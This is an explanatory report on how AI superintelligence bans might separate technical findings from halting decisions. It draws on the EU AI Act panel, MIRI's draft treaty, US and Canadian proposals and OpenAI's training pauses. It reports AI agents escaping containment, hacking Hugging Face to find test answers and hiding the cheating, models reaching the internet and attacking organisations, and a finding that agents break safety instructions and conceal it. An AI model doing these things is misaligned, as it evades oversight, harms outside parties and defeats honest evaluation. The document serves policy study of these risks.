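# Who Finds That an AI System Is Superintelligent, and Who Decides to Halt AI Development

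## From testing an AI system to halting its development

Artificial superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across cognitive tasks. Some researchers and legislators want governments to ban building it, because they doubt that humans could control such a system or survive it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently. Neither the treaty nor the bill is in force.

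Under either ban, someone would have to determine what a given system can do, and someone would have to order the work to stop. Nuclear inspectors, health officials and drug regulators have worked for decades under different rules about whether the same body does both, and the people now drafting AI law disagree about whether it should.

Getting from evidence to a halt takes four steps. The first is a *technical finding*, a statement of what a system can do or what happened, based on tests, inspection or other evidence. The second is a *formal determination*, the official act of applying a legal label such as "superintelligent" or "non-compliant" to the facts. The third is a *halting decision*, in which someone chooses to stop or suspend development and accepts the downsides. The fourth is *enforcement*, which means making companies and governments obey.

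The example of an invented model, Tamarack, shows how the steps differ. A company has finished training Tamarack, and a government institute has begun testing it. The first results arrive on 3 March and worry the testers.

### What the tests can establish

Testers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make it easy to compare models. Expert trials cost more. In some, specialists and the model attempt the same work under the same conditions. RE-Bench, which Scher and colleagues cite, compares AI systems with human experts at AI research in this way. Other trials measure the difference between people working with the model's help and people working without it. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute use both benchmarks and expert trials, and can draw on official knowledge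 of weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack. A 2025 Senate bill, in the copy at congress.wiki, would create a US testing programme to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI.

All these methods produce scores and comparisons. Suppose the institute tests Tamarack against leading experts in 40 professional fields, with one working day for each task. Tamarack does better than the experts in 17 fields, about as well in 13 and worse in 10. When the testers allow two weeks for each task, Tamarack leads in only 11 fields, because people gain more from the extra time. When they return to one day and replace the leading experts with average practitioners, Tamarack leads in 29. All these results are correct, so whether Tamarack is better than humans at most cognitive work depends on which humans it is compared with and how long they get for each task.

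People can also accept a real measurement and still disagree about whether an AI system meets a legal definition. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. According to Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR found that they were improving about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. The Sanders–Casar bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen, who opposes the bill, thinks people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly." He adds that a system able to "automate" research would qualify however much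 it sped up the work, and that the sponsors themselves have described today's models as able to do this. He also objects that the bill would ban systems already in use. Its supporters may not regard that as a fault, but the meaning of "greatly" is open to dispute whatever one thinks of the bill.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Tamarack may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. High scores can also mislead. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that Sanders cited when he announced his bill. More than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide the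 cheating. A score from that exercise would have overstated how well the agents could do the assigned work and left out the break-in, which was much more alarming evidence of what they could do.

Testers cannot test the most dangerous capabilities directly, for example by letting a system try to destroy humanity. They have to test narrower abilities instead, such as breaking into a replica of a power company's network, planning the production of a pathogen, or keeping a deception going for weeks. Somebody then has to judge from those results whether the system has the more dangerous capability.

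### Two legal definitions

A legal definition turns this evidence, which is a matter of degree, into a yes or no answer, and drafters have drawn the line in very different places. Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as any AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would enable it to plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

Sanders and Casar define a superintelligent system by two criteria, either of which is enough, and the wording of both changed during September 2026. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early that month, the first criterion covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which included overthrowing or undermining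 the US government.

The bill they introduced three weeks later is narrower in one respect, because matching human cognition no longer seems to be enough. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Allison Mollenkamp, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), also describe a system that "exceeds" human cognition.

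Suppose that, besides its results in the 40 fields, Tamarack took control of two of eight replica power networks in a sealed exercise, and that the testers found nothing worse. The table applies each definition to the one-day trial against leading experts.

| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Tamarack |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity | No |
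| Bill summary, early September (Sanders and Casar) | Matches or exceeds humans over a broad range of tasks | Probably yes: level or ahead in 30 of 40 fields |
| Same summary, other alternative | Could disempower humanity, including by undermining the US government | Open to argument |
| Bill as introduced (Stan) | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | No: ahead in 17 of 40 fields |
| Same bill, other alternative | Could destroy or disempower humanity | No |

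On the same evidence, Tamarack is probably a superintelligence under the sponsors' summary but is not one under the treaty. It also falls just outside the bill as introduced, but that result depends on which comparison group officials choose. If they read "human" to mean the average practitioner, Tamarack leads in 29 fields and the ban applies.

Any system that meets the treaty's definition also meets the introduced bill's, because the bill's second alternative covers any system able to destroy humanity. But a system could meet only the bill's definition if it outdid people at most desk work and had no means of wiping them out.

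The ranking reverses on computing power. Both texts limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. According to Stan, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. A new run of either size would violate the treaty but fall below the bill's threshold for a pause.

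Scher and colleagues prefer a count partly because numerical caps avoid disputes over what words mean. Their precedent is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They also propose that the parties presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Officials could then treat Tamarack's maker as a would-be builder of superintelligence before anyone had tested Tamarack. But the number matches the danger only loosely. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 operations in later years more capable than one trained with the same number now.

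### Who applies the label

The formal determination matters most to the question of whether to have one body or two, because it looks like a scientific conclusion but is already a legal decision. The institute's report on Tamarack might run to 300 pages of scores and caveats, but someone eventually has to sign a statement that Tamarack is, or is not, a superintelligence under the law. If the law requires a halt for any system found to be superintelligent, a scientist who signs that finding shuts down a company's main project. If a minister signs the statement instead, she is ruling on evidence that she probably cannot assess herself.

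Whoever signs the finding must also weigh *false alarms*, which halt development of a system that is not superintelligent, against *missed alarms*, which let development of a superintelligent one continue. A stricter reading of the definition produces fewer false alarms but more missed ones. Test results cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed alarm.

Existing institutions differ in who takes this step. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report their findings and a board of member states decides whether a country has complied. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General declares an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks outside advisers to vote on a drug, but it makes the decision itself.

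The decision to halt development raises questions that examining Tamarack could not answer. Officials would have to decide whether the order should cover this one model, everything its maker is training, or every large training run in the country, and how long it should last. They would also have to consider what rivals abroad would do in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused unilaterally, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in and outside the tech industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. An official could accept the institute's entire report, agree that Tamarack is superintelligent, and still think that a halt by one country would do more harm than good. Officials might also find a model's test results frightening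 enough to suspend work on it, even if it meets no definition of superintelligence.

Enforcing a stop order again requires technical experts. The order does not itself shut down any computers, and the company may hold copies of Tamarack in several countries. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips are idle or doing permitted work, and prosecutors have to pursue anyone who violates the order. Determining whether the company has complied requires a new technical finding, so the whole process can start again.

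### Credibility and speed

Ways of dividing up these steps can be compared on two measures. The first, *credibility*, is the extent to which people who dislike a finding still accept it. Approval from people who wanted the result is poor evidence of credibility. If the institute reports that Tamarack outperforms experts at almost everything, what matters is whether the company, its investors and the government that hoped to profit from it accept the finding. If the report is reassuring, what matters is whether the campaigners who were demanding a halt accept it. Credibility differs from accuracy, since people can reject a correct finding or accept a wrong one. It matters because a halt depends on the cooperation of many who will lose by it.

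*Speed* is the time from the first evidence to action. Suppose the determination on Tamarack comes on 2 May, the order to stop on 9 May, and the machines stop on 11 May, 69 days after the first evidence. Counting from the determination would give only nine days and make the response look fast, because it would leave out the 60 days spent repeating tests and arguing over what they meant.

The two measures can conflict. A review by outside scientists might persuade some doubters but add three weeks. Haste can also cause delays later, if the company doesn't believe the finding and spends the summer fighting it in court.

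The rival designs differ in who may call Tamarack superintelligent and who may order a halt to its development. Supporters of *separate bodies* would have one body report what Tamarack can do and another decide whether to halt, usually politicians who must answer for any harm the halt causes. Supporters of a *single body* would let the institution that made the finding also order the halt. Supporters of an *automatic consequence* would write the halt into law or contract beforehand, so that it follows without a further decision once someone has determined that Tamarack is superintelligent.

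## The case for experts who find and politicians who decide

Supporters of separate bodies first point to the harm a halt could do. Suppose the institute that tests Tamarack concludes that the model is a superintelligence. Halting its development might put thousands of people out of work, hurt the pension funds that invested in its maker, delay medicines it was helping to design and give a foreign rival the lead. The testers know a great deal about AI systems, but nobody chose them to decide which of these losses the country should bear. They probably know no more about pension funds or Chinese industrial policy than other well-read people do. A minister or a legislature has a mandate to make such choices and can consult economists and diplomats as well as testers. Under a treaty, delegates whom governments appoint and can recall would make these decisions.

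Dividing the work should also make the finding easier to believe. Suppose the institute could shut down any company whose model it found superintelligent. If it found that Tamarack was superintelligent, Tamarack's maker could say that the institute had reached the finding that gave it the most power, and that its budget would grow with every alarm. If it cleared Tamarack, campaigners could say that its directors had been afraid of having to defend a shutdown in court. Outsiders could not easily check either accusation, and people could use either one as an excuse to dismiss the whole 300-page report. The testers might also soften their wording if they knew that it would close a company within days, and they would have less at stake in what they wrote if someone else made the decision.

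Experts still have a stake in what they find. Warnings that make the news may win them grants and invitations, and any tester can guess how a nervous minister will respond to a given paragraph. The argument also assumes that testers can report facts without making political judgements, which some philosophers of science deny.

Separate bodies also make mistakes easier to trace and correct. If the testers measured something wrongly, other testers can repeat the work. If a minister worried too little about false alarms, no experiment will reveal it, but voters can remove her. When one body does both jobs, it can defend a bad decision by saying that the science left it no choice. If the report and the order come from different bodies, people can see which was wrong. This works much better for false alarms than for missed dangers, because voters cannot punish a minister for failing to stop a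 system that then kills them.

### Climate science and mad cow disease

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, reviews published research for the world's governments. Under its rules, reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI body modeled on the IPCC.

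The rule still lets scientists say a good deal about policy. When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on global warming of 1.5 °C, which appeared in October 2018. The scientists found that some coral reefs would survive at 1.5 °C but almost none at 2 °C. They also calculated that holding warming to 1.5 °C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030, but they did not tell governments to choose that limit. Scientists reporting on Tamarack could likewise say that if the government wants to be sure the model cannot attack power networks, its maker must keep it off the internet or stop running it. The minister would still have to decide whether that assurance justified the restrictions.

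Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, and the scientists can block wording that contradicts the chapters. Having approved the summary, governments find it awkward to disown. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, although the IPCC's member governments had approved its summary by consensus two months before. The delegates eventually welcomed its "timely completion". States would be unlikely to fight over a verb if endorsing the finding had no consequences for them, so the episode is some evidence that the IPCC's findings matter even to governments that dislike them. But none of the four had to change its policy. The process was also slow. Governments had asked for the report nearly three years earlier, whereas in the Tamarack example even 60 days of testing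 and argument looked slow.

The European Union adopted a similar division after a food scandal. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in British cattle in 1986. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and for years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people.

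The public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Ministers had thought the risk remote and were so worried about a public overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. Supporters of separate bodies tend to say that a conflict of interest corrupted the science, but BSE is better evidence that such a conflict damages credibility. Once the reassurances proved wrong, people had an obvious reason to suspect the ministry's motives, whatever those motives had been.

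In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess food risks scientifically. EFSA publishes its opinions but cannot ban anything. The European Commission, the EU's executive, and the member states together decide what to do about a risk, and may weigh economic and social factors as well as the science.

The arrangement has worked at reasonable speed in some cases. In January 2013 EFSA reported that certain uses of three neonicotinoids, a common type of insecticide, posed high risks to honeybees. The member states did not reach the majority needed to approve or reject a ban, so the decision passed to the Commission, which restricted the chemicals that May. Two manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, challenged the restrictions in court and lost in 2018. EFSA's independence did not persuade the companies, though it may have helped persuade the judges. The restrictions stayed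 in force throughout the case.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly follows this pattern. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can alert it to risks.

The panel raises it by sending a *qualified alert*. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with *systemic risk*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that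 its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on a model at about the same threshold. In the EU, passing the threshold only brings extra duties, such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The Commission chose that threshold because an alert could have serious consequences for the company concerned. Only a third of the members, or 20, need to agree for the expert in charge of a task to ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but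 must give its reasons.

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it chooses not to, it closes the alert. Suppose the panel sends an alert about Tamarack on 3 March. The office should decide by 17 March. But if it asks for more evidence on 16 March and the panel takes ten days to supply it, the alert counts as complete only on 26 March, and the deadline moves to 9 April. The regulation does not limit how often the office may ask for more evidence.

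The Act does not oblige the Commission to respond to an alert with any measure. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 itself is weaker. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

Those powers are considerable. In the European Commission's text, *Article 91* covers demands for documents and information, and *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, with access to its source code if need be. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with such a request. It can also settle the matter by making the company's own promises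 binding.

Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that a pause in training is a way of reducing risk, but the measures the article explicitly names concern models on the market. If Tamarack's maker had finished training the model and was using it only inside the company, an order to withdraw it from sale would achieve nothing.

The Commission also makes the formal determination. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition on high-impact capabilities. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert. After six months, a company can ask the Commission to reconsider a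 designation if there are new reasons.

The EU has separated finding from deciding less fully than supporters of separate bodies might like. The panel can raise an alert on suspicion alone, but most of the work of establishing the facts falls to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission decides how to respond. The Commission may appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, but it doesn't have to. It also appoints the panel's members and chair, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The rules protect the panel well from AI companies but less well from the Commission. Members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission decides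 every two years whether to renew their terms.

The panel has existed only since June 2026. The European Commission announced on 1 June that it had appointed 60 experts, in a press release titled *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in universities, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

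In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting to discuss models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the experts that the first requests for information had gone out to developers of the most advanced models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

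After that meeting the panel contributed questions for the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

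The Commission's account of 25 November mentions no qualified alert, and no formal investigation had opened by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, the panel could warn about a model still in the laboratory and the Commission might be unable to act.

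More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still collecting facts. It is hard to blame the division of labour for this slow pace, since the panel was brand new and the delay came mostly from the Commission's exchanges with the companies. These events haven't tested the alert either, because an alert matters most when the Commission would rather leave a model alone, and here the Commission was already looking into the problem.

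### The United Nations, the US Congress and Canada

The UN separates experts from power more than the EU does, because the UN's experts report to no one who can order a halt. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive, which is the IPCC's rule almost word for word. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the panel's co-chairs and also sits on the EU's panel, so the two are not wholly independent checks on each other.

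In September 2026 the panel issued its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, summarises it. The experts found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson they drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

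The advantage of a panel that prescribes nothing is that a government opposed to strict AI laws could still accept its findings. But this panel had no decision-maker to report to. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on this matter, so each government must decide for itself whether to restrain the companies on its territory.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill for a national testing programme, would give the two jobs to different branches of government. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored it. The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience of secret testing, would examine models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have to hand over code, training data and other material on request. A company that refused could not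 release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalising the development of superintelligence.

Companies would be penalized for refusing the tests. A company that cooperated and got alarming results could continue until Congress stopped it, which would normally require a law passed by both chambers and signed by the president. The people making the findings would not be especially independent, either. The president can fire the energy secretary at will, and a president who wanted American companies to stay ahead might prefer a reassuring report.

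Canada's proposal is the least developed. AI minister Evan Solomon describes an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). By 3 December he was calling for governments to set it up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The board would make the findings, but he does not specify who could block a release.

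Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared the new board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Every year the Financial Stability Board names the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital. Its recommendations have no legal force. If the new board followed this pattern, it would name the dangerous models, and each government would decide whether to stop the ones within its reach.

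### When the deciders ignore the finding

All these designs let the people in charge do nothing. A minister could read the institute's report on Tamarack and still allow the company to continue, perhaps because it employs 9,000 people in her constituency.

Supporters reply that publishing the report makes it harder for the minister to ignore a finding, because she has to say why she is not acting on it. If she disputes the finding, other experts can check her reasons. She can also accept it and argue that a halt would do more harm than good, but then voters know what risk she is taking on their behalf. If Tamarack later causes a disaster, she cannot claim that nobody warned her. If the institute had reported to her in private, she could have avoided all of this by keeping quiet.

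There is some evidence that this division of roles works. After the IPCC's 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the country's target, and by June 2019 it had passed a law to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Public knowledge of the Hugging Face attack has had a similar but smaller effect on the EU so far. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what companies say about their own models, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' declarations.

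A less encouraging case from EFSA's history began in 2005, when it published a favourable opinion on growing maize 1507, a crop genetically engineered to resist insects. Many European voters and governments disliked such crops, and the Commission left the application undecided for years. It took a lawsuit by the company behind the maize to get the application moving, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because here the experts were reassuring and the politicians were cautious. Still, the opinion had been public for eight years with little effect, and the company made progress because it had a legal right to an answer.

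The EU's AI rules do not clearly guarantee that the public will learn of an alert. The European Commission's regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but it does not list alerts by name. The panel sends alerts to the AI Office through a secure channel, and its members sign declarations of confidentiality. The rules cover giving reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. The office might close an alert about Tamarack without the public learning that 31 experts had voted for it.

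Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how Tamarack took over two replica power networks would help anyone who wanted to attack a real one, and spies would know what to steal if the institute announced that the model is superintelligent. The institute could publish its conclusion and withhold the methods. But then the company and other doubters would have to take more of the finding on trust, so it would lose some of the credibility that separating it from the political decision was supposed to provide.

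A law could meet much of the objection by requiring the experts to publish at least their conclusion and the minister to respond publicly, with reasons, within a fixed number of days. She could still refuse to order a halt. Supporters of separate bodies have to accept that she will sometimes be wrong to refuse, because they want someone to be able to reject a halt that the experts' evidence seems to justify.

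## The case for one body that both finds and halts

Supporters of a single body would let the people who tested Tamarack stop its development without waiting for the minister to act. Politicians could object afterwards.

Some of what testers know is lost when they report to a minister instead of deciding themselves. The testers who watched Tamarack take over two replica power networks know which result was probably a fluke, which test they set up badly and which result still worries them. Much of this never gets into their 300-page report, and the minister cannot easily judge the answers to her questions. But the handover took only seven of the 69 days in the earlier timetable, so removing it would save fairly little time.

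A tester with the power to halt could save much more time by acting on half-finished results. On 3 March the institute had only a worrying first batch of scores. Because its testers could only report, they had to build a case strong enough to persuade a minister, which took until May. With the power to halt, they could have stopped work on Tamarack on 4 March, finished the tests during the halt, and let the company carry on if the worry proved groundless. This would cause more false alarms, though each halt would be short if the tests went quickly.

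Two bodies can also blame each other. If the minister lets Tamarack continue and it causes a disaster, she can say the report was full of caveats, and the testers can say they warned her. Supporters of separate bodies think the split shows who was wrong, but it does so only if the report is clear. The director of a single body would have to answer for both the finding and what followed from it.

Finally, people may ignore a finder that has no power to act on its findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot change aviation rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996 and killed 230 people, the board urged the aviation agency that December to make airlines reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The agency took some steps against sparks in the tanks, but did not issue a final rule on the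 vapour until July 2008.

A regulator that does both jobs can act much faster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors and can also close them. In March 1987 it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered a shutdown that same month. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

### Who can stop a training run under MIRI's draft treaty

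MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 applies this idea to AI, but it does not give the experts final authority. Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body, staffed by specialists and led by a Director-General. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would have authority over it.

The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, though the Technical Body could authorise some, for example for safety tests or medical technology. Its power to order a pause therefore mostly applies to runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Before such a run starts, the host country must report the training code and data and estimate the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The Technical Body may then monitor the training and ask for copies of the half-trained model. If it sees "worrisome AI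 capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it decides that continuing is safe.

Suppose the treaty is in force and an American company is training a model called Tamarack with 5 × 10^23 operations. On 3 March a half-trained copy takes over a replica power network. The Technical Body can order a pause that day without anyone's permission. It does not have to show that Tamarack meets the treaty's definition of superintelligence, or that the company has broken a rule.

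If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also act beyond individual runs by immediately changing the limits on training, the number of chips that a company may keep outside monitored facilities, or the boundaries of banned research. On 3 March she could cut the ceiling on training from 10^24 operations to 10^23, which would outlaw runs of Tamarack's size in every member country. The new ceiling would lapse after thirty days, on 2 April, unless both Council members approved it. A stop that takes effect at once and expires unless a higher body confirms it is called a *provisional order*.

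If Washington and Beijing do nothing, the lower ceiling expires on 2 April, but the pause on Tamarack continues because Article IV sets no end date for a pause. Inaction by the two governments therefore leaves in place the technical staff's decision to stop a particular run, but ends their tightening of the rules for everyone.

However, any government on the Council can veto a decision of the Technical Body, alone and without giving reasons. The United States could cancel the pause on Tamarack to protect an American company, even if every specialist on the staff thought the model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the Technical Body can decide quickly, but that its decisions stand only if no member vetoes them.

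Articles III and IV set no deadline for a veto and no minimum length for a pause. The United States could veto the pause within an hour, before anyone had tested a second copy of Tamarack, or wait until June. The wording on emergency changes is also ambiguous. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that no state can end them sooner. But the Director-General heads the Technical Body, and each member can veto that body's decisions. The drafters could fix this by barring vetoes for the first few days. Without a rule like this, the technical staff can stop a run first, but a government might be able to reverse the stop almost immediately.

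Oddly, the veto also leaves China with more power to prevent a run than to stop one. China's inspector can keep Tamarack's training from starting by withholding approval. Once training is under way, China cannot order a pause itself or stop the United States from cancelling one that the Technical Body orders. China might argue that the company needs new written approval to restart, but Article IV does not deal with restarts after a veto.

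The Council can put pressure on the Director-General too. It appoints her for four years, can renew her term once and can recall her. The Council decides by consensus, so recalling her would presumably take both members, and a state that cancels one of her orders could not dismiss her alone. But either member could refuse her a second term, and the members fund the Technical Body. So a Director-General in her third year might hesitate to pause a project that either government cares about.

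*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to MIRI's draft, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This draft contains the same power to pause training and the same thirty-day rule, but the council above the technical staff has 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten rotate among regions. If the council cannot agree on an emergency change within 24 hours, it decides by simple majority. With all 15 voting, it would take eight votes to end the Director-General's lower ceiling and ten to remove her.

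This version protects the technical staff better, but it would let other countries outvote the United States and China on their own AI projects. Scher and colleagues think that no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small Council can change the rules faster. The two countries may refuse to sign without a veto.

### OpenAI stops its own training

AI companies are the nearest existing example, since they test their own models and can stop work on them. OpenAI stopped work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, first after the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned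 run, and it admitted that tighter security had brought great cost and delays.

A rule in the same document illustrates much of the case for a single body. When monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unresolved doubt is therefore enough reason to pause. Staff would find this rule hard to follow if they had to send each doubt to another organisation for a decision.

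The rule worked less smoothly in practice. On 20 September a research model in training got limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff should have paused the run within half an hour or shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI was slow to stop the run even though it had the evidence, the authority and the machines in one organisation.

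OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI made the decision itself, and neither TechSpot nor the Associated Press names the person or committee that made it. The Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," so OpenAI would also judge whether it had done enough to resume. According to TechSpot, the company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new training run instead.

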